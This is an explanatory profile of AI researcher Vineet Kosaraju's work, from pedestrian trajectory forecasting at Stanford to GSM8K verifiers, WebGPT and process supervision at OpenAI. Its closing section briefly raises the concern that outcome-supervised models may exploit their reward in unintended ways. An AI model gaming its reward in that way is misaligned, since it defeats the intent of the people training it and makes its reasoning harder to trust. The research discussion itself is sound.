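# Vineet Kosaraju: from Stanford research to reasoning models at OpenAI

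## Who is Vineet Kosaraju, and what was the Stanford research about?

Vineet Kosaraju is an AI researcher at OpenAI. His best-known work is on getting language models to reason through mathematics. He is the second author of the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and described training verifiers, which are models that estimate whether a proposed solution is correct. He is also the second author of "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023), and OpenAI names him as one of 21 foundational contributors to the reasoning research behind its o1 model. Earlier, at Stanford University, he worked on forecasting where pedestrians will walk.

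Much of the public account of those earlier years comes from a single weak source, the *Vineet Kosaraju* page on The Org, a site that collects companies' organisation charts. It lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from Stanford, a post as head teaching assistant for CS230 (Stanford's deep learning course), internships at Tesla (on vision for Autopilot) and Google (on generating personalised content), and a start at OpenAI in July 2020. It gives no dates for the degrees or the internships. Stanford University's *CS230 Deep Learning* page includes convolutional networks and LSTMs among the course's topics, and the papers described below use both.

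The papers are firmer evidence than The Org, but they cover less. Four papers from 2019 and 2020 give Stanford as Kosaraju's affiliation, and the last, from July 2020, specifies the computer science department. The *Vineet Kosaraju* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a January 2021 paper on robotic manipulation as the first with OpenAI colleagues, which is consistent with a move in mid-2020. The Org is the only source for the degrees, the teaching post, the internships and the exact month of the move. Business Insider's *Two Valley teen programmers have started a movement* supports one other item on The Org's list, MathAndCoding, a volunteer organisation that Kosaraju co-founded before university to teach children to program.

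### Forecasting where people will walk

Trajectory forecasting means using the recent positions and surroundings of people or vehicles to predict where they will move next. Self-driving cars and delivery robots need it to avoid hitting people. In the version Kosaraju worked on, the input is each pedestrian's position on a flat map at eight moments over 3.2 seconds, and an image of the scene. The output is each pedestrian's next twelve positions, over 4.8 seconds.

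One difficulty is that the same past can lead to several futures. *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier model from the same Stanford group, was built around this fact. Suppose two people are walking straight at each other, and one of them will step aside, 0.5 metres to the left half the time and 0.5 metres to the right the other half. If a model must give one answer x for that person's sideways position, and its training penalises the squared distance between its answer and what happened, it does best by minimising ½(x − 0.5)² + ½(x + 0.5)², which equals x² + 0.25. The minimum is at x = 0, so the model forecasts that the person walks straight on into the collision, which hardly ever happens. Sadeghian, Kosaraju and colleagues (2019) gave this averaging effect in *SoPhie* as their reason for wanting a model that produces many paths.

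Gupta and colleagues had used a generative adversarial network (GAN) for this. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained with opposing objectives. The generator takes the observed paths and a vector of random numbers (the noise) and outputs a future path. The discriminator takes a recorded or generated path and scores how likely it is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real paths from generated ones, and the generator to raise the scores of its own paths. New noise produces a different path for the same scene, so a user can sample as many futures as needed.

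### SoPhie

Sadeghian and colleagues added an image of the scene and a way to give some neighbours more weight than others, both of which Social GAN lacked. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time, turns each person's path into a vector. For each pedestrian, the model sorts the others by distance, with room for 32 people, and a small network weights them. This weighting, called social attention, allows a person ahead in a corridor to count for more than a person behind. Physical attention applies the same idea to the image. A convolutional network extracts visual features from the scene, and the model learns which regions to weight heavily for each pedestrian, such as an upcoming bend in the path. Both weighted summaries then go into the generator with the noise.

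To check the social half of SoPhie, Sadeghian and colleagues counted how often forecast pedestrians came within 10 centimetres of each other. On average, 1.36% of pedestrians per frame did so in SoPhie's forecasts, against 1.72% in Social GAN's and 0.19% in the real recordings. SoPhie's pedestrians therefore came that close about seven times as often as real ones, and in two of the five scenes Social GAN had slightly fewer near-collisions. Sadeghian and colleagues call the benchmarks of the time naive and ask for better ones.

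SoPhie lists Amir Sadeghian first and Kosaraju second, but marks them as equal contributors. The last author is Silvio Savarese, whose Stanford group did this whole line of work. The other authors are Ali Sadeghian of the University of Florida, Noriaki Hirose of Stanford, and Hamid Rezatofighi of both Stanford and the University of Adelaide.

### Social-BiGAT

Later the same year, in *Social-BiGAT*, Kosaraju, Sadeghian and colleagues (2019) criticised their own previous paper, SoPhie. It sorted neighbours by distance, which builds in a human assumption that distance is what matters. They also argued that the noise in both Social GAN and SoPhie had failed to produce distinct kinds of behaviour. Both models had learned one kind with a lot of variation, whereas real people show several. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. This time Kosaraju is listed first,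 again marked as an equal contributor with Sadeghian, and is the only author with a contact address on the paper. That suggests a leading role, though neither paper sets out who did what. Roberto Martín-Martín of Stanford and Ian Reid of Adelaide joined Rezatofighi and Savarese as co-authors.

The model first converts each observed path into displacements, or how far the person moved at each step. A small network and an LSTM turn these into one vector per pedestrian, vᵢ. A convolutional network processes the scene image, and physical attention weights the resulting features for each pedestrian, much as in SoPhie.

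The social part is new. Kosaraju and colleagues replaced the sorted list with a graph attention network (the "GAT" of the title), in which every pedestrian is a node with a connection to every other. For pedestrians i and j the network computes a raw score

eᵢⱼ = a(Wvᵢ, Wvⱼ)

where W is a matrix and a is a small function, both learned in training. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one,

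αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

and pedestrian i receives the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼWvⱼ. With three people in view and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No term in these formulas forces nearby people to the top, so a companion some way off can outweigh a stranger close at hand if the training data bear that out. Several such layers follow one another, and by the later ones the vector for each neighbour already reflects that neighbour's own neighbours.

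The generator takes the pedestrian's vector, the social summary, the physical summary and the noise, and a second LSTM turns them into positions one step at a time. Two discriminators then score the path. The local one looks at a single person's past and future path joined together. The global one also uses the scene and the other pedestrians, so it can give a low score to a path that would look fine on an empty pavement but cuts through a group.

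What remains is the link between the scene and its noise, which Kosaraju and colleagues borrowed from Bicycle-GAN, a 2017 method by Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues for translating one kind of image into another. A generator can often satisfy a discriminator while making almost no use of the noise, and then every draw comes out much the same. Social-BiGAT therefore includes an encoder that works in the opposite direction, from paths back to noise, and training runs round two loops:

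- Noise to paths to noise. The generator produces paths from a random vector z, and the encoder estimates z from those paths. The loss is the absolute difference between the estimate and the original. If z left no trace in the paths, no encoder could recover it, so this loss pushes the generator to make z matter.
- Paths to noise to paths. The encoder converts the real future paths into a noise vector, and the generator has to reproduce the real paths from it. A further term keeps the encoder's vectors close to the normal distribution from which the model will draw its noise later, when no real future is available.

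The encoder pools its output over all the pedestrians, so one noise vector, z, describes the whole scene. Kosaraju and colleagues tested its effect by holding a scene fixed and changing z. In one scene, two pedestrians went from keeping clear of each other to nearly colliding. In another, a walker reached the same endpoint by a straighter or more curved route, and in a third, two people slowed down sharply. The method was meant to produce readable differences like these, but the examples are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't report how often changing z produces such clear effects.

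### How good were the forecasts?

Researchers in this field report two measures of error. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the real position, averaged over the predicted steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. If a person walks through the points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), in metres, and the forecast was (1, 0.3), (2, 0.6) and (3, 1.2), the errors are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 metres, so the ADE is 0.7 metres and the FDE is 1.2 metres.

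Kosaraju and colleagues used two standard datasets, ETH and UCY, with recordings of real pedestrians in five outdoor scenes. They trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. The baselines were a plain linear model, Social LSTM (a 2016 model that predicts a single path), a version of Social GAN, and SoPhie. Each cell gives ADE / FDE in metres.

| Model | ETH | HOTEL | UNIV | ZARA1 | ZARA2 | Average |
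|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.33 / 2.94 | 0.39 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 1.59 | 0.62 / 1.21 | 0.77 / 1.48 | 0.79 / 1.59 |
| Social LSTM | 1.09 / 2.35 | 0.79 / 1.76 | 0.67 / 1.40 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 1.17 | 0.72 / 1.54 |
| Social GAN | 0.87 / 1.62 | 0.67 / 1.37 | 0.76 / 1.52 | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 1.21 |
| SoPhie | 0.70 / 1.43 | 0.76 / 1.67 | 0.54 / 1.24 | 0.30 / 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.78 | 0.54 / 1.15 |
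| Social-BiGAT | 0.69 / 1.29 | 0.49 / 1.01 | 0.55 / 1.32 | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 1.00 |

Social-BiGAT has the best averages in the table, which were the basis for the paper's claim to the state of the art. They slightly overstate its advantage, because nearly all of the gain over SoPhie comes from one scene, HOTEL. Without that scene, the mean ADE over the other four is 0.48 for SoPhie and 0.475 for Social-BiGAT, a difference of half a centimetre. On HOTEL, the plain linear model beats every neural network in the table, presumably because people there mostly kept going in the same direction.

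The linear model also did this at a disadvantage. It and Social LSTM made one forecast each, while the three GAN-based models each drew 20 and were scored only on the one closest to the real path. A robot on a pavement can't know in advance which of its 20 forecasts will be closest, so results with fewer draws matter, and Kosaraju and colleagues reported them. With a single draw, Social-BiGAT's average ADE rose from 0.48 to 0.61 metres, SoPhie's to 0.71 and Social GAN's to 0.85. This seems a better argument for Social-BiGAT than the headline table, since its lead over SoPhie is about twice as large with one draw as with 20.

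That second comparison gives SoPhie's errors with 20 draws as 0.526 and 1.030, but the main table gives 0.54 and 1.15. If the lower figures are right, Social-BiGAT's lead in FDE shrinks from 15 centimetres to 3.

The full model's average errors were 0.48 and 1.00, and removing either the noise encoder or the graph attention network raised them. Without the encoder they were 0.52 and 1.07, and without graph attention they were 0.52 and 1.09. In SoPhie's own tests, the image appeared to be the more useful half of that model, at least on the Stanford Drone Dataset, a larger collection of overhead views of a university campus. The ADE there was 18.4 pixels with no attention of either kind, 16.5 with physical attention to the image, and 16.3 with social attention added.

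Researchers in the field continued to cite both models. *Knowledge-aware Graph Transformer for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2024) cites both, and *Where Do You Go?* (2025) cites SoPhie. These citations show that the two papers are part of the field's history, but not whether anyone still builds on their methods.

### Shapes, molecules and the move to language

Kosaraju was also second author, with Tchapmi and colleagues, of *TopNet*, a paper on three-dimensional shapes that appeared at CVPR 2019, the same computer vision conference as SoPhie. A depth camera captures only the side of an object that faces it, as a cloud of points. The paper's network fills in the rest by branching like a tree, from one vector for the whole object to 2,048 points. Its error on a standard set of shapes was 33.9% lower than that of the next best method, though Wang (2020) reported finer detail in *Cascaded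 Refinement Network for Point Cloud Completion*.

The last Stanford paper is less substantial and its main result was negative, but it is the first on Kosaraju's list to use a language model. In *BERT Learns (and Teaches) Chemistry* (2020), Payne, Srouji and colleagues trained BERT, a language model design from Google, on 250,000 molecules written as strings of symbols. They hid 15% of the symbols and trained the model to fill them in. Adding the features BERT learned to standard descriptions of atoms barely improved toxicity predictions, raising the score from 0.815 to 0.817 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kosaraju is the last of four authors and is also thanked in the acknowledgements for consultation, which suggests that he advised on the project more than he built it.

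The chemistry paper uses much of the vocabulary needed to understand what came next. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. BERT fills in gaps in text, while the models behind ChatGPT predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, from everything before it, and write by repeating that prediction. Pre-training is the first, general round of training. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. Payne and colleagues fine-tuned their model to predict solubility and two other properties of molecules, and it did better than the same network trained from random weights.

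Reinforcement learning works without example answers to imitate. The language model makes an attempt and receives a reward (say, 1 if the answer to a sum is right and 0 if it is wrong), and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. Developers now commonly combine these stages. Microsoft AI (2026), for instance, pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-written material, continued training with an emphasis on science, maths and code, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

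A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. If a model is asked the price of twelve pencils at three for £2, it might write that twelve pencils make four groups of three and that four times £2 is £8, then answer £8. Chains can be much longer and less tidy. In its notes to an interview with OpenAI researchers, the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes o1 backtracking and correcting itself.

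A model that can write one such solution can just as easily write a hundred, and some of them will be wrong. In the pedestrian experiments, the researchers could easily pick the best of 20 forecasts because they already knew where everybody had walked. With a new maths problem, nobody has the answer to compare against. Kosaraju's first widely known paper at OpenAI was about how to choose a solution in that situation.

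## What did Kosaraju work on in the first years at OpenAI?

Kosaraju's first paper at OpenAI came from its robotics team, about six months after the move from Stanford. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) aimed to train a single neural network to control a robot arm and arrange objects on a table in any layout a person asked for. The experiments, all run in simulation, used two networks, named Alice and Bob, that each controlled a copy of the same arm. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and Bob then starts from the original layout and tries to reproduce Alice's final one. Bob earns reward for matching it and Alice earns reward when Bob fails, so training pushes Alice towards harder layouts as Bob improves. Every goal is achievable because Alice has just reached it. When Bob fails, it is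 also trained to imitate Alice's moves. Bob solved none of the test tasks without this imitation, but with it learned to push, flip, lift and stack one or two blocks without ever training on those tasks directly. Networks that did train on them directly made no progress, and those trained on a hand-designed series of easier exercises never learned to lift or stack. In a larger version with up to ten objects of varied shapes, Bob could also complete tasks such as setting a table, but had trouble with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks.

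The paper lists its 15 authors in random order, so the order doesn't reflect their contributions. According to a statement at the end, Kosaraju was one of six people who built the simulation environments and one of six who configured the vision system. Hyeonwoo Noh and Lilian Weng designed the self-play algorithm.

By October 2021 Kosaraju was working on language models. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the GSM8K problems and a method for solving more of them. Karl Cobbe and Kosaraju are equal first authors and the two corresponding authors, and John Schulman is last. The paper doesn't list each author's contributions, but OpenAI's announcement of the work gives some indication of them. Only Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman signed it, and they thank the other nine authors at the end.

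### Building GSM8K

The project started from a weakness of GPT-3, the family of language models OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 writes a solution one token at a time and can't go back to correct it, so an early mistake usually ruins the rest. Cobbe and colleagues wanted a set of problems that were simple to understand but that GPT-3 often got wrong for this reason.

Freelancers on the hiring site Upwork wrote the first thousand problems, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, helped produce the rest. The writers could start from questions that GPT-3 had generated or invent their own. To keep the problems varied, the team computed how similar they were and warned writers who reused a template. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a solution in ordinary sentences. One problem is to work out how much food a kennel needs for a week if each of its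 three German shepherds eats 5 kilograms a day and each of its two bulldogs eats 3. The answer is (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7, or 147 kilograms. The fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) answered 56, because it counted only one dog of each breed.

Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or dropped those with conflicting answers. A second check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. The finished set has about 8,500 problems, around 7,500 of them for training. The test set has 1,319, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026).

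### How the verifier works

The obvious approach was to fine-tune GPT-3 on the training problems and have it write one solution to each new problem. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% this way, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They call that extrapolation naive, but it gives an idea of why they looked for something else. Their method has five steps:

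1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the training problems.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each of those problems.
3. Label each solution 1 if its final answer matches the known answer, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
5. For a new problem, generate 100 solutions, score them all with the verifier, and return the one with the highest score.

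The last step, best-of-n selection with n = 100, can succeed only if at least one of the 100 solutions is right. If each solution has a 5% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure is lower. This is why the generator goes through the training problems only twice. With more training, its single best guess kept improving, but its 100 guesses became too similar and included a right answer less often. Kosaraju's research on pedestrians had dealt with a similar lack of variety in sampled paths.

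The verifier is a language model with an extra output that estimates, after every token, the probability that the solution is correct. If vₜ is the estimate after token t and c is the solution's label, the training penalty at that token is (vₜ − c)². A verifier that made only one estimate, at the end of the solution, learned faster at first but soon began to memorise its training examples. The label c depends only on the final answer, so the individual steps are not checked. This is called outcome supervision. Kosaraju's next maths paper used feedback on individual steps.

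The weakness of such labels is easiest to see in an example. Suppose Ana buys two notebooks at £2 each and a pen for £5, and the question is how much she spends. The generator writes three solutions, and the verifier gives them these (invented) scores:

| Solution | Working | Answer | Label if used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 notebooks × £2 = £4, and £4 + £5 = £9 | £9 | 1 | 0.88 |
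| B | 2 notebooks + £2 = £4, and £4 + £5 = £9 | £9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| C | £2 + £5 = £7 | £7 | 0 | 0.15 |

Best-of-n selection returns B. Its answer is right, but B adds the number of notebooks to the price instead of multiplying them, which works only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. With three notebooks, the same reasoning would have given £10 instead of £11. Since A and B have the same label, a verifier trained on solutions like B would learn to score them highly.

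Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call such solutions false positives. A DeepMind study that also used GSM8K, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), therefore reported two error rates, one for wrong final answers and one for right answers with a wrong step in the reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had people read solutions that Llama and Qwen models from 2024 had written for harder problems. The study still found false positives with every model and dataset, and best-of-n selection didn't make them noticeably rarer.

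### What the verifier achieved

Fine-tuning alone got the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 to 20.6% on the test problems. It scored only 5.2% without writing out any steps, so most of its ability depended on the chain of thought. With a verifier, the smaller model did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) quotes the larger model's results as 35% with fine-tuning alone and 57% with a verifier of the same size.

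Cobbe and colleagues compare the small model's gain to making it 30 times larger. That is fair for accuracy but leaves out the computation needed to run the models. If the computation per solution is proportional to model size, writing 100 solutions with the small model and scoring them all takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model. The saving comes from not having to train the larger model.

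In its announcement, OpenAI reported that a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60% on a test of GSM8K problems and the system scored 55% on the same problems. OpenAI didn't give the number of children or problems, so the five-point gap means little. It also said the system was nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3, but the ratio between the 57% and 35% figures is closer to 1.6.

The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it was memorising the right answers and learning little about sound reasoning. With more problems it overtook fine-tuning, and the large verifier needed fewer problems to do so than the small one. Extrapolating from these results, they expected the gap to keep growing beyond GSM8K's 7,500 training problems.

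The small model's results improved as more solutions were sampled per problem, up to about 400, and then got worse. A larger pool contains more right solutions, but also more wrong ones that the verifier scores too highly, and best-of-n selection will pick those. Taking a vote among several of the top-scored solutions partly fixed this. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

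The verifiers were probably not checking the reasoning very closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest this is because the verifier may often rely on rough clues. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a later design meant to make the checking more explicit. The verifier writes out its own chain of thought about a solution before answering yes or no, and the score is an average over several such attempts. When a verifier of this kind selected among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

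Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI cite concurrent work by Shen and colleagues, *Generate & Rank*, which also trained a model to rank solutions to maths problems. *Generate & Rank* worked with mathematical expressions and used one model to both generate and rank them. The OpenAI paper used solutions written in ordinary sentences and a separate model for each task, and gave more evidence on how the amount of training data affects results.

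### Where GSM8K stands now

GSM8K is now largely solved. By early 2025 the best models scored about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting it, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025). To find out how much of the remaining 5% was the models' fault, Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 of the test questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They found 26 bad questions, including one that starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty, and one more question whose official answer was wrong. These 27 make up 9% of the sample, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that under 2% of the problems were seriously flawed. The true share could be higher, since the check would have missed any bad question that every model answered as expected. Vendrow and colleagues removed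 the bad questions to make a "platinum" version, on which a perfect score should be possible.

When most scores are in the nineties, errors like these can decide the ranking. The Stanford AI Lab describes a set of 997 GSM8K questions in which human reviewers had found 88 invalid ones, again about 9%. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked third from the bottom before the correction and second from the top after it.

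The other problem is that the test questions and their answers are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. To test for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same style and difficulty for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families were among those with the most consistent drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

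More recent evidence of leaks is more direct. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs of memorised text in four small models on between 21.2% and 78.1% of the GSM8K questions it checked, depending on the model. It found none in a version with redefined arithmetic operators, which can't have been in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions with their official solutions, covering 80.1% of the set over many runs. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. If every leaked question counts as wrong, ERNIE's score falls from 91.21% to 17.21%. The lower figure is a minimum estimate of its ability, because it might have solved some of those questions anyway.

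But memorisation doesn't explain the strongest models' results. In 2024, researchers at Apple reported that GPT-4o's accuracy on reworked GSM8K problems fell from 94.9% to 63.0% when they added an irrelevant detail to each, and argued that such models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with newly written details, since the originals weren't public, and at first found a similar drop. But many of the new details could reasonably have affected the answer, such as a second price for the same item. Another model classified the detail as truly irrelevant in 117 of the 945 questions, and on those GPT-4o and two Claude models lost at most two percentage points, which could be chance. So the better models can do maths at this level, and a high GSM8K score no longer helps to tell them apart.

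### WebGPT

Best-of-n selection was also central to Kosaraju's third OpenAI paper, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021). The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model reads part of a page and issues a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. After browsing, it writes an answer based on the passages it quoted and cites them. It learned the commands from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. A question like why some words count as rude has no answer key, so instead of a verifier the team trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The best system wrote 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69%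 of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit. Nakano and colleagues consider the first comparison more meaningful, partly because both sets of answers had references the judges could check. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Judges preferred its answers to those of the plain fine-tuned model 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the best-of-64 answers.

Kosaraju had a smaller part in WebGPT than in the verifier paper. According to the WebGPT contribution statement, he, Jeff Wu, William Saunders and Xu Jiang made key contributions to the project's code. Nakano, Hilton, Suchir Balaji and Schulman jointly led the project, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper, and Cobbe was one of four advisers.

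## What did the process supervision paper show, and has it held up?

The 2021 verifiers were trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right. Kosaraju's next maths paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), addressed that weakness. The paper came out in May 2023 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. It tests whether a model judges solutions better when it is trained on people's grades for every step. This feedback, called process supervision, produces a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. The 2021 verifiers were outcome reward models (ORMs), which are trained with outcome supervision and score whole solutions.

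Hunter Lightman is the first of the ten authors, Kosaraju the second and Cobbe the last. The paper lists these three and Yura Burda as its primary authors. Kosaraju clearly had a central part, but his exact role is unknown because the paper doesn't describe what each of the four did.

DeepMind researchers had already compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K in 2022 and found about the same share of wrong final answers with either. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model (GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions), much more human feedback, and harder problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a 2023 talk about the paper, Lightman said the best score on MATH was 6.9% when the collection was released and 50.3% shortly before GPT-4.

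Lightman and colleagues judged each reward model only by its accuracy in best-of-n selection and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the generator.

### How people graded the steps

The generator wrote one step per line so that people could grade each step separately. In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. The solution uses x for the numerator and 3x − 7 for the denominator, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5 and works towards x = 14. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the final answer but not a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

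In the talk, Lightman said many of the labellers were doctoral students in maths and physics who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job with slightly better pay. Before the main phase, the labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

At first the labellers graded several possible next steps at each point in a solution, which was slow and repetitive. For about 95% of the data they instead read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Stopping there kept the comparison with outcome supervision reasonably fair. Both kinds of feedback show that a correct solution has no mistakes, and for an incorrect solution, process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake.

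The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI released all of it. To get enough problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. Other researchers now use those 500 as a separate benchmark called MATH-500.

### From step scores to a choice

At the end of each step, the PRM estimates the probability that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities:

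score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The result is the PRM's estimate that every step is correct. Here are two candidate solutions to the fraction problem, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Candidate A | p | Candidate B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7 | 0.10 |
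| Score | | 0.90 | | 0.10 |

Candidate B forgets to double the 7, and that one step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Multiplying the step scores also slightly penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while three give 0.86. The team also tried using only the lowest step score instead of multiplying, and counting neutral steps as negative, but all four combinations scored within a percentage point of each other.

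An ORM's training label marks solution B as wrong, but the model has to infer where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues think this explains most of the difference between outcome and process supervision. On hard problems, nearly every solution contains a mistake, so another "wrong" label adds little information, but the location of the mistake is still informative.

### Choosing which solutions to label

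Because labels were expensive, the team used active learning, which means choosing the training examples likely to improve the model most. They mostly gave the labellers solutions that the current PRM scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. The team collected the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each one.

They estimated the benefit in a separate experiment with smaller models. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. From the slopes of lines fitted to the results, they estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. The largest set produced worse results than the trend predicted, perhaps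 because it included a fifth of the available solutions, which left less room to be selective.

The 2.6 figure doesn't include the effect of retraining between rounds. When the team tried retraining with the small models, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the results were no better. It is therefore unknown whether retraining helped PRM800K.

### The results on MATH

With 1,860 solutions to choose from for each of 500 problems, the PRM picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more solutions, much as the 2021 verifier had.

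The PRM could pick out correct solutions even when they were very rare. Only 0.1% of the generator's attempts to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, about two in 1,860, reached the right answer, −√3, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first. But it also missed mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random one back, and the problem is to find the probability that the bags then match. The PRM missed the error in a solution that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. Bob has two balls of the colour he was given, so there are ten favourable outcomes, and the answer is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

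### Was the comparison fair?

The two reward models' training data differed in ways that could each have affected the result. The ORM's set was about ten times larger and consisted of randomly sampled solutions, while the PRM's was selected by active learning and contained mostly wrong solutions. Like the 2021 verifiers, the ORM also learned from false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

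Separating these effects with human labellers would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM as a substitute for them. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with three kinds of feedback:

- Process supervision, with the large PRM judging each step up to the first mistake.
- Outcome supervision from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if it accepted every step.
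- Outcome supervision from the final answer alone.

Process supervision performed best at every training set size. Outcome supervision from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of outcome supervision from checking final answers. This suggests that false positives explain part of the ORM's disadvantage and that the rest comes from the lack of information about where the mistakes are. Lightman said in the talk that much more data might close the remaining gap.

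Lightman and colleagues consider outcome supervision from the large PRM the fairer baseline, because they suspect that MATH makes false positives seem a bigger problem than they would be elsewhere, but they invite readers to disagree. Their baseline is the stricter test of whether step-level feedback itself helps. But a developer with only an answer key would be using final-answer supervision, and the practical gain over that is larger. The experiment could also explain DeepMind's result, because a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and the advantage appears when there are more step labels.

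MATH problems are discussed online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. To check, the team used recent AP exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and the AMC, a maths competition. These exams came out after GPT-4's training data had been compiled, and the team used 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
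| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the rows add up to 234. The PRM scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, which its labels didn't cover. Its lead over the ORM was smallest, about four points, on the AMC, the hardest of the four exams.

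### The alignment argument

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer. Outcome supervision rewards whatever produces the right result, so a model may learn to exploit the reward in unintended ways. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved, which should make the model's reasoning easier to follow and closer to what people intended.

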